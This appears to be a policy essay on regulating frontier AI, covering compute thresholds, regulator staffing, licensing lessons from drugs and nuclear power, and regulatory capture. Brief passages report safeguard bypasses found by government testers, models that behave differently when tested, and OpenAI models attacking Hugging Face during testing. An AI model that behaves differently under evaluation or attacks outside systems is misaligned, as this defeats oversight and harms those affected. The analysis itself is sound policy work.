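Outsiders have trouble estimating how much computation went into training a model. The latest count from Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists 33 public models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the European threshold, and another 22 that are probably below it but might not be. The list stops around the middle of 2025, so the true number is now probably much higher. Epoch AI had enough information for a high-precision estimate of only nine of the 33. For many of the others, it estimated the figure from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch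 AI tried this method on Qwen-2.5 72B, whose real figure was 7.9 × 10^24, it got 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the threshold.

More efficient training also weakens the threshold. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 23 in three years. A developer who needed 9,500 chips for a month would then need only about 420 to train an equally capable model, far below the threshold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that models people can run on their own computers may escape the strictest European duties in this way.

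Companies keep building bigger models, so a fixed compute threshold also catches more and more of them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set its threshold ten times higher, but that would only have delayed the problem. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Unless someone updates the threshold, officials will spend more time on models that have become ordinary and may miss small ones that are as capable as the large ones that once worried them.

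The threshold also doesn't count computation used after training. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 20 per cent of its attempts, and a computer can check the answers. If the model makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent, with no change in its training total. "Reasoning" models also use more computation on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold attaches any duty to this kind of computation. It also cites earlier work on other ways to stay below the threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models.

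Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, worries that if the size of a training run stops being the main source of progress, many more companies could reach the frontier, which would overwhelm regulators who had relied on watching a few large ones. A law's wording can also become a poor fit. The European rules cover "models", which seemed natural when legislators wrote them, but more of the danger may now come from agents and other systems built around a model.

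So far the leading companies still use enormous data centres, so a compute threshold covers them. It works best as a filter for choosing which models officials examine first, because compute is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is. The AI Act allows for this by treating the threshold as only a presumption of systemic risk and letting the European Commission designate models below it. But someone with the right expertise then has to examine the model.

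### The people who would do the checking

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the strongest government team in the field. In 2025, it reported having more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. To recruit technical experts, it can pay them double the normal civil service salary, partly by counting the cost as research spending, and approve new posts in batches instead of one at a time (Farrell 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*).

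The results suggest that officials can understand frontier AI if a government pays for the work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company didn't release it to the public. The institute published results from its own tests within six days. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network.

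The institute also learns things that companies don't publish. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that the institute's testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they tried. This took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A company has little reason to publish a comparison like that, and it usually can't test a rival's unreleased model.

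However, the institute has no power to stop a release. Companies give it access voluntarily, and could in principle stop doing so. The European Commission's AI Office does have enforcement powers, but it is short of experts. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

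The unit that oversees the most powerful models has 35 to 38 people, according to published reports. The higher number comes from AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), which described 38 additional staff who may be the same people counted in other reports. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article, gives the whole AI Office about 145 employees and says the work on powerful models alone will probably need more than 150. It attributes slow hiring largely to rigid pay. Farrell adds that the office gives technology specialists one-year contracts, renewable for at most six years, and that by April 2026 it still hadn't filled a lead scientific adviser post advertised in late 2024.

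The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico. In January 2026 the Commission appointed an official with a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in telecoms policy, but no direct experience in AI safety.

The American nuclear regulator has roughly 2,800 staff for 94 power reactors, or about 30 per reactor, though some of those staff oversee other things, such as medical radiation. By comparison, the European unit had about one person for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's old list. If the threshold and the number of staff stay the same, there will be between three and nine models per person by the end of 2028.

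The AI Office has at least started quickly, sending its first formal requests for information in August, within four weeks of getting its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Office asked leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring. It sent other requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data, which is mainly a copyright matter.

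Sending a letter is much easier than judging the reply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI, who wants the Commission to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That would make sense for a unit of this size. By October, the Commission was already facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

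The American equivalent of the British institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Biden administration set up as the AI Safety Institute. It develops standards and tests models that companies agree to share. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, roughly an eighth of the British institute's annual funding.

In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips, had about $191 million and fewer than 600 staff to control exports ranging from machine tools to satellite parts. It handles nearly 40,000 licence applications a year. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) reported that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Controlling chips is easier than judging an AI model, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, but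 the bureau still lacks the staff to do it thoroughly.

In the earlier break-even example, the law was worth having if it had a 30 per cent chance of working. If poor staffing cuts that chance to 10 per cent, the expected benefit falls from 1.2 points to 0.4, and the law does more harm than good. A bill's budget, pay rules and hiring rules can therefore matter as much as the duties it creates. Some reformers would avoid the problem by having private bodies do the checking.

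### What licensing did to medicines

Licensing demands more expertise from officials than any other common form of regulation, because they must approve an activity before it can begin. Advocates most often cite American drug law as an example.

A West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and around 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severe defects, often with missing or shortened limbs. In September 1960 another company asked the FDA for permission to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. She became more suspicious when British doctors reported nerve damage in patients. The FDA still hadn't approved the drug when doctors linked it to the birth defects in late 1961.

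Kelsey could refuse to approve thalidomide without predicting the birth defects, because the law required the company to show that the drug was safe and it hadn't done so. This is the greatest advantage of licensing when nobody knows exactly what might go wrong. But the company had also given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for "investigational" use, which the law then allowed with little supervision. The FDA found 17 affected babies in the United States, including some whose mothers had got the drug abroad.

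In 1962 Congress tightened the law to require companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Companies now had to wait for the FDA to approve a new drug, instead of being free to sell it after a fixed period unless the agency objected. The FDA also gained more control over human trials.

Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the new law and about 16 a year afterwards. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used the earlier trend to predict how many they would have introduced without the law, and attributed nearly all of the fall to it. He found little sign that the drugs still being introduced were better, and concluded that patients had lost about as much as they would from a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their medicines.

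Critics noticed that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962 and also fell in other countries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had tightened its rules less. In the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. If the British fall would have happened in America anyway, American regulation explains the remaining factor of two. Halving research productivity is still a large loss, but it is smaller than Peltzman's raw numbers suggest.

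Counting new drugs to estimate the 1962 law's harm also means treating the absence of a useless drug as a loss. The law made the FDA review medicines it had cleared since 1938, with help from the National Academy of Sciences. By 1984 the FDA had decided on most of the 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. Patients were better off without those, and a fair estimate of the law's harm has to allow for that.

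The history of drug regulation partly supports both sides. Officials with ordinary scientific training stopped a disaster, but a stricter version of the same system probably delayed many useful medicines.

### What licensing did to nuclear power

Nuclear power is a harder case for advocates of regulation. It is very safe, even with the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima included. Our World in Data estimates that it causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. But it has become very expensive in America. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were meant to cost about $14 billion, but they cost more than $30 billion and were seven years late.

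People disagree about how much of this is the regulator's fault. Critics say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept changing its requirements while plants were under construction and demanded ever lower risk regardless of cost. Others blame bad management, unfinished designs, high interest rates and a workforce that no longer knew how to build reactors. The company that designed the Vogtle reactors went bankrupt during construction.

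*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that more than half of the rise in the cost of American plants between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as engineering and on-site supervision. It linked about a third of the increase in direct costs for the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, to safety requirements. Regulation can also raise soft costs by causing delays and rework, so these figures don't settle the dispute over its role. But licensing alone can't explain the American increase, because South Korea also licenses its reactors, and Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that its building costs fell as it repeated standard designs.

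Expensive reactors can lead to more deaths if people burn coal instead. A large reactor produces roughly 8 terawatt-hours a year. At the average death rates above, generating that much power from coal would cause about 200 deaths a year, while the reactor would cause about one every four years. The nuclear regulator's job was to make reactors safe, and nobody would have blamed it for deaths caused by a coal plant. An AI agency would need an explicit duty to consider what people will use if it refuses a licence, because its officials will otherwise have little reason to do so.

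### An FDA for AI

*Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* is a debate, hosted by Shapira, on whether AI needs something like the FDA. Tegmark, an MIT professor, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and opposes the prohibition.

Ball said that nobody could define superintelligence in a statute without banning useful systems too. Tegmark replied that the law could instead list harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. The company would have to show, with numbers, that its system was unlikely to cause these harms, and experts with no financial stake would decide whether it had.

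Tegmark used thalidomide as his example, but he wrongly said that it had harmed over a hundred thousand American babies, when the FDA had kept it off the market. The true story supports his argument better, because Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, blocked a danger that was not specified in any statute.

Regulators ask a plane's manufacturer to prove many positive facts, for example that the metal in a turbine blade meets a standard, rather than that the plane will never crash. Ball's best objection is that he doubts anyone could list such facts for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered that the government could set just the overall target. He said a nuclear company has to show that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years, and can then choose its own design. The American nuclear regulator does use a similar figure as a benchmark for each reactor, but as a guideline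 rather than the simple legal test Tegmark described.

Engineers can calculate the chance of a meltdown because they know how often pumps and valves fail and how those failures combine. Nobody can do a similar calculation for an AGI's goals, a problem that also weakened Hibbard's 2003 comparison with nuclear plants. Testing doesn't solve this problem either. If 3,000 independent tests produce no disaster, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that the true disaster rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests. Even then, the results mean little if the model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently.

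For the most powerful systems, Tegmark's licence might therefore be impossible to get. He said his own group had studied a popular plan for controlling superintelligence and found that it failed 92 per cent of the time in their most optimistic scenario. If the agency took such results seriously, licensing would amount to a ban. Tegmark would be content with that, but Ball thinks researchers have to build much of a system to find out whether it is safe. He fears that a ban with exceptions for research would give a monopoly to whichever group had official permission.

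Ball also expects the agency's job to grow. If the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he wouldn't worry much, because he expects it would clear every model. He would worry about a board of interest groups that could also consider job losses, since it might block a model that was good for nearly everyone. Tegmark agreed that this could happen. There is already some sign of a broader job in Europe, where the same office deals with loss of control, deepfakes and copyright. The copyright letters may not have taken any time from the safety unit, which is one of six, but the units share a budget and political leadership. A law can reduce the problem by limiting the agency's power to a short list of catastrophic harms.

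The two men disagreed about timing too. Ball wants companies to release products, courts to deal with the harm, and governments to write rules once people know what works. He thinks rules written too early lock in mistakes. The FDA's system, for instance, measures average effects in large groups of patients, which works badly for treatments tailored to one person's cancer. Tegmark accepted that learning from accidents had worked for cars, but said it wouldn't work for a technology where the first bad accident might leave no chance to learn from it. Ball conceded that lawsuits can't deal with a loss larger than the company can pay. He doubts that such a loss is likely, and would rather control physical bottlenecks such as the companies that make DNA to order.

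Tegmark also has an answer to the story of Alice. He guesses that AI companies spend about 1 per cent of their budgets on safety, far less than drug companies spend on trials, and he expects a licensing law to increase that spending. It probably would, but drug companies spend their trial money on what the FDA requires, so Alice might get many more colleagues and still have no time for the dangers that aren't on the list.

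AI differs from drugs most clearly in when the danger starts. An unapproved pill in a laboratory doesn't harm anyone, but the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. An agency that checked models only before release would have been too late. The FDA also controls when a company may begin trials on people, and an AI agency would need a similar power over training and testing. It would then need staff who understood unfinished models, which outsiders know least about.

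Better design would answer many of Ball's complaints but might not change his mind, because he put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at roughly 0.01 per cent. If he is right, even a perfect agency would have almost no such risk to remove. Tegmark put the chance of losing control without regulation at over 90 per cent, which would probably make even a clumsy agency worth trying, as long as it didn't make things worse. The agency's quality matters most to people whose estimates fall in between, at perhaps 5 or 10 per cent.

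## Whether companies will shape the rule for themselves

An agency could employ plenty of experts and still end up serving the companies it regulates. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Both people who oppose AI laws and people who want much stricter ones often warn about it.

The classic account is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argues that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and designs it mainly for its own benefit. A cash subsidy attracts new companies that share it, but a rule that keeps newcomers out, which only the state can impose, avoids this problem. Stigler noted that the board regulating American airlines had not admitted any new major airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000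 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the railway.

Voters put up with such rules because each voter loses so little. Suppose a licensing law for advanced AI keeps out new competitors, and each of 330 million Americans pays $3 a year more for AI services. That comes to about $1 billion a year. Four licensed companies get $200 million each, and the rest goes to paperwork. Each company would willingly spend $20 million on lobbyists to get the law. A customer who spends an hour reading the bill loses more than $3 worth of time and can't stop it alone. If a few customers pay for a campaign against it, everyone else benefits for free, so most people wait for somebody else to pay.

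Stigler's evidence only partly supported his thesis. The truck limits fitted it well, but when he tried to explain why some states had licensed a given occupation earlier than others, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. His figures also show that small firms had more influence in politics than in the market, which complicates the picture of giant companies writing the rules. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas worth 11.4 per cent of the oil they used, and the largest got 3.8 per cent.

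Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) added an explanation of how such rules win public support. Yandle had reviewed federal regulations in the 1970s and expected companies to welcome his attacks on the costly ones, but some were afraid he would succeed. He compared these companies to bootleggers, who sell illegal alcohol and so like laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists want the same laws for moral reasons and campaign for them openly. Officials are content too, because a simple ban is easy to apply.

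The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. But opponents of regulation form similar alliances too. A professor who believes in open-source software and an investor who dislikes liability can campaign against the same bill. Yandle's theory helps explain why a law passes or fails, but it is little help in judging whether the law is good, since bootleggers profit from a ban on Sunday sales however much or little harm Sunday drinking does.

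### How companies influence AI policy

The most detailed study of these influences in American AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts from Congress, universities and think tanks, including some in Europe. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

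| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or computing power that shapes research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
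| Media capture | Influence over press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying bodies that write standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

These numbers measure what worried the experts, which may differ from what changes policy most. Lobbying is the easiest channel to observe. Industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. They also report that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

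People also move between government and industry, which is known as the revolving door. Two interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former French official known for criticising technology companies. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the European Union's AI Act. An official who hopes for a job in industry may go easy on future employers even if nobody offers a bribe. The interviewees disagreed about how much this has mattered in AI so far. A law barring agencies from hiring industry staff would reduce the problem but worsen the shortage of experts.

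Regulators who rely on companies for information can end up favouring them, even if every official is honest. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which officials who care only about the public still lean towards industry, because only industry can give them the information they need. The resulting regulation may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

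Officials can also come to see the world as the industry does, often without noticing, which is called cultural capture. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described executives who claim that anyone who really understood AI would not be afraid of it. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies' own safety techniques, such as evaluations and alignment methods, also serve to influence the law. A company that invents a safety test can more easily persuade officials that the test is enough. But people in the industry disagree about AGI, and some of those most frightened of it work for the companies building it.

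Most interviewees did not believe American AI policy was already captured, but most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. The use of regulation to hold back competitors came up in only three interviews, and one of those experts thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety rules are especially easy for powerful companies to exploit, and that captured rules would cause particular harms and injustices. This is plausible because few outsiders can check a company's claim that a rule is necessary, and legislators find it awkward to vote against safety. His argument concerns what could happen and does not measure any capture that has already occurred.

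AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found 249 cases that fitted 27 patterns of corporate capture in 100 news articles published around the time of the AI Act negotiations and three AI summits. This is good evidence that companies try to influence policy, but it doesn't establish how often they changed it, or whether the public was worse off when they did.

### What would prove it

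In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that people diagnose capture far too easily. In their view, anyone who alleges it must give an account of what the public interest required that is specific enough to be proved wrong. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

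This is a demanding standard, and Carpenter and Moss admit that it will miss some real cases, because companies don't usually write down that they are acting against the public. They think false accusations are currently the more common mistake. Almost every rule helps somebody, so anyone who looks for a winner will almost always find one.

Historians' favourite evidence of capture shows how hard capture is to prove. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who later became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". The letter is damning evidence of Olney's intentions, but he was predicting what the commission would do, and that prediction still has to be checked against what it did. In another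 famous case, radio regulators refused in 1927 to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations. Moss and a co-author later found no evidence of improper pressure from those stations, and listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

A company's support for a law doesn't prove regulatory capture. The company may think the law is right, or want protection from a less careful competitor, as in the race models, where each developer would slow down if the others did. It may prefer one predictable rule to fifty different ones, or want to hurt smaller rivals. A company could give the same testimony for any of these reasons, and a law that raises its profits can still save lives. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives the example of drug trials, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

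Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests judging the public interest by the laws that Congress has passed. This helps when an agency ignores its instructions, but there is no federal law on frontier AI to use as a standard. Readers have to choose their own, for example by estimating whether a stricter rule would pass the break-even test.

Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a rule brings benefits worth 10 and costs 4, so the public gains 6. If industry influence removes 3 of the benefits, the public still gains 3. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, and the sensible response is to repair the rule. If the influence removes 7, the public is worse off by 1 than with no rule. They call this strong capture, and it can justify abolishing the rule or starting again. They suspect strong capture is rare.

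### Altman asks for a licence

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He proposed safety standards, independent audits and a new agency that would license AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Critics at once saw Stigler's pattern, because OpenAI had the best-known model in the world and a licensing requirement might stop others from catching up.

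But Altman also said that the rules should not burden startups or open-source projects below the threshold. With that exemption, the licence would have applied mainly to OpenAI and a few companies at least as rich, though it could still have slowed a challenger about to cross the threshold. The industry was also divided on the idea. IBM's witness at the same hearing opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

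OpenAI was less keen on regulation when an actual law was close. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a forum post, notes that the company lobbied the European Union not to classify GPT as "high risk", which would have imposed strict requirements. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. AI had become much more capable since 2023, so he can't have changed his mind because the danger had shrunk.

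In 2023, Altman asked for a rule that would bind both OpenAI and its rivals, while OpenAI was seeking lighter rules in Europe. By Carpenter and Moss's standard this was not capture, because Congress never created the agency and no policy changed. The request may have helped companies by making them look responsible while Congress debated an ambitious plan it was unlikely to pass, though nobody has shown that this was its purpose.

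### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which preceded SB 53, is a better test because the legislature passed it. The final bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass deaths or attacks causing $500 million of damage, but would not have needed a licence.

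OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in many AI companies, opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Opponents also warned that the bill would crush startups and open-source software, although hardly any startup could spend $100 million on training one model. The open-source complaint was stronger, because a developer that gives a model away can't easily control what others do with it.

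Elon Musk, who owns a frontier developer, supported the bill. Anthropic at first asked for changes. After legislators dropped a planned new state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened, Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. One of his objections was to the threshold that protected small companies, because it limited the bill to the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

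Most of the big companies here wanted no state rule, which is the opposite of what Stigler's theory of entry barriers predicts. It is harder to say whether they captured the outcome. They acted openly and got what they wanted, so their intent is clear. Causation is the weakest part of the case for capture, because some academics and Democratic members of Congress also urged a veto, and Newsom later signed SB 53. The case is still reasonable if SB 1047 would have passed the break-even test, but there is no case if it was a bad bill, because the companies' interest would then have matched the public's.

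The amendments are just as ambiguous. Anthropic helped weaken an agency's power to act before a disaster, and that power matters more if the disaster might be irreversible. But a new state agency would have faced the same shortage of experts as the European Union.

### Money for elections

AI companies' spending on federal lobbying is growing quickly from a low base. According to official disclosures, OpenAI spent about $1.8 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025, while Anthropic's spending rose from about $0.7 million to a little over $3 million. Meta spent more than $26 million in 2025, though that total covers all the issues it lobbies on.

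The sums for elections are much larger. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on campaigns as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It reported receiving about $50 million in the second half of 2025, according to its filings with the Federal Election Commission. Half came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and nearly all the rest from Andreessen Horowitz or its founders. The group announced a total of $125 million, which appears to include pledges. Early in 2026 Meta set aside $65 million for groups working on state elections.

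Leading the Future says it wants a single national framework for AI, but its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, one of the few binding state laws on AI. Without a strong national law, defeating state laws leaves developers with fewer rules. If Congress were about to pass such a law, the dispute might be about which level of government should act.

Anthropic has spent money on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

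The accusation is worth investigating. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that competitors have to adopt those practices while the large companies avoid new expense. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, requires large developers to publish safety plans, and Anthropic had already published one. But the law's strictest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it does little to keep startups out. Anthropic also favours tight controls on chip exports, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. It would clearly benefit commercially, but that does not settle whether the controls are wise.

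It isn't clear how much influence all this money buys. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no significant effect or had the opposite of the expected effect. But the review predates super PACs, and because it looked at votes, it would miss cases where a group scares legislators out of sponsoring an AI bill in the first place.

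### Boeing and its regulator

The 737 MAX also shows what can happen when a company checks itself. Under an arrangement Boeing adopted in 2009, its managers chose and supervised the employees who did certification work for the FAA. Those employees had previously answered more directly to the agency. A House committee reported in 2020 on an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 per cent of the employees said they had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

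Boeing had a strong reason to keep pilot training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed time in a simulator. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about software that could push the plane's nose down. Those officials decided what training pilots needed, and they let Boeing leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

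This evidence of intent and effect is unusually good, but a company that has to deceive officials hasn't captured them. The House committee found something closer to capture when FAA managers overruled their own specialists on safety questions after Boeing objected. In October 2018, after years of industry lobbying, Congress also passed a law that pushed the FAA to delegate even more. The first crash came later that month. Congress reversed course in 2020 and gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act for it.

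Flying became much safer over the same period, while manufacturers' employees were doing much of the certification. By the FAA's count, deaths per passenger on American airlines fell by about 95 per cent in two decades. That figure excludes the two MAX crashes because they happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia, where the authorities had relied on the FAA's approval. Even so, aviation looks like weak capture at worst. The FAA should have been more independent of Boeing, but abolishing it would have made no sense.

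Even a weak aviation regulator has help, because crashes are public, investigators can usually find the cause, and airlines stop buying a plane that frightens passengers. An AGI regulator may not have that help when a model's worst faults show up only inside the company. A law that relies on outside auditors still has to specify who chooses them and who can dismiss them.

### When the captured law is no law

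People who fear regulatory capture often conclude that the government should do less. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that new technology laws tend to entrench the largest companies because the laws' benefits are concentrated and their costs are spread out. He would rather leave AI mostly to long-standing general law, such as liability for causing harm.

The same arithmetic can also keep a good law from passing. Suppose a compulsory safety test would cost four companies $50 million a year each and lower each American's annual chance of dying in an AI accident by 1 in 10 million. Among 330 million Americans, that would prevent 33 deaths a year. American agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so the test would be worth about $430 million a year and cost $200 million. Yet each person's share of the benefit would be only $1.30 a year, so the companies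 would again have far more reason to organise.

Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for industry's weakening of rules. They think it is now probably much more common than industry using rules to build entry barriers, which fits what most AI companies wanted in California. One way to weaken rules is to have a federal authority override the states. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, federal bank regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks. A federal AI law that cancelled state rules and put little in their place would be similar.

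Doing nothing therefore doesn't protect against capture, because companies can lobby for that too. But large, scattered groups can defeat rich companies when the harm is near people's homes. Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980 over fierce objections from the chemical industry, after newspapers reported on toxic waste under homes at Love Canal in New York. Voters also rejected data centres in 2026.

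Groups other than AI companies might also capture an AI agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and treats lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens as the greater concern. Stigler counted occupational licensing among the ways a profession keeps out competition, and a safety agency with a broad mandate would give these groups a place to ask for similar protection.

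### What to look for in a bill

None of the following signs proves capture, but each is visible in a bill's text or public record and is a good reason to ask who wanted it.

- The duties cost about the same for every company, and small ones get no exemption. A $10 million compliance bill is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $50 million.
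- Existing models or companies are exempt, while newcomers need permission, especially from a board that includes their competitors.
- An exemption or threshold happens to fit one company. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies had tried to weaken the AI Act by widening its open-source exemption and raising its compute threshold.
- A company that follows its own safety plan automatically complies, whatever the plan contains.
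- The company chooses, pays and can dismiss the people who check it.
- The bill cancels stricter state laws without replacing their duties.
- Outsiders can challenge the agency in court for acting, but not for failing to act.
- The agency has no money for its own experts, doesn't publish its meetings with companies, and lets officials leave at once for jobs with them.

Some safeguards conflict. Splitting regulation among several agencies makes it harder for a company to win over all of them, but Moss and Carpenter warn that it can also spread scarce expertise too thinly. That is a serious drawback for AI, where agencies are already short of experts.

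It also helps to compare a bill's successive drafts with the letters companies sent about it between drafts. If a duty disappeared soon after a company objected to it, the next question is whether the objection was correct.

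## Whether the state will misuse the power it gains

To control AGI, a state has to find out what developers are building and be able to stop them, and officials could use either ability for purposes unrelated to safety. Sceptics worry that such a state would race for military advantage, or spy on its citizens and censor them, and that a few people who control the state's AI could seize power permanently. Regulation adds more to some of these dangers than to others.

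### Weapons, surveillance and censorship

A government can already join an AI arms race without an AI law, by buying models and paying for research. But a law can make the race worse if it restrains companies and exempts the armed forces, as the European Union's AI Act does. Dangerous work may then move into military programmes, where outsiders see least. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed tainted meat. But governments do sometimes hold back, as President Nixon did when he gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed.

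AI makes surveillance much cheaper. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, and watching 330 million Americans as closely would take nearly 1.9 million staff. If a model instead read everything Americans write and receive, at 10,000 words per person per day and $0.20 per million words, it would cost $660,000 a day, or about $240 million a year. The $0.20 price is illustrative, but a rich government could easily afford even ten times the total.

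A safety law adds to this danger if it gives officials access to what people type into AI models. Companies already hold such records. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company keeps customer data from Claude Fable 5, a powerful model it released that June, for 30 days to catch misuse.

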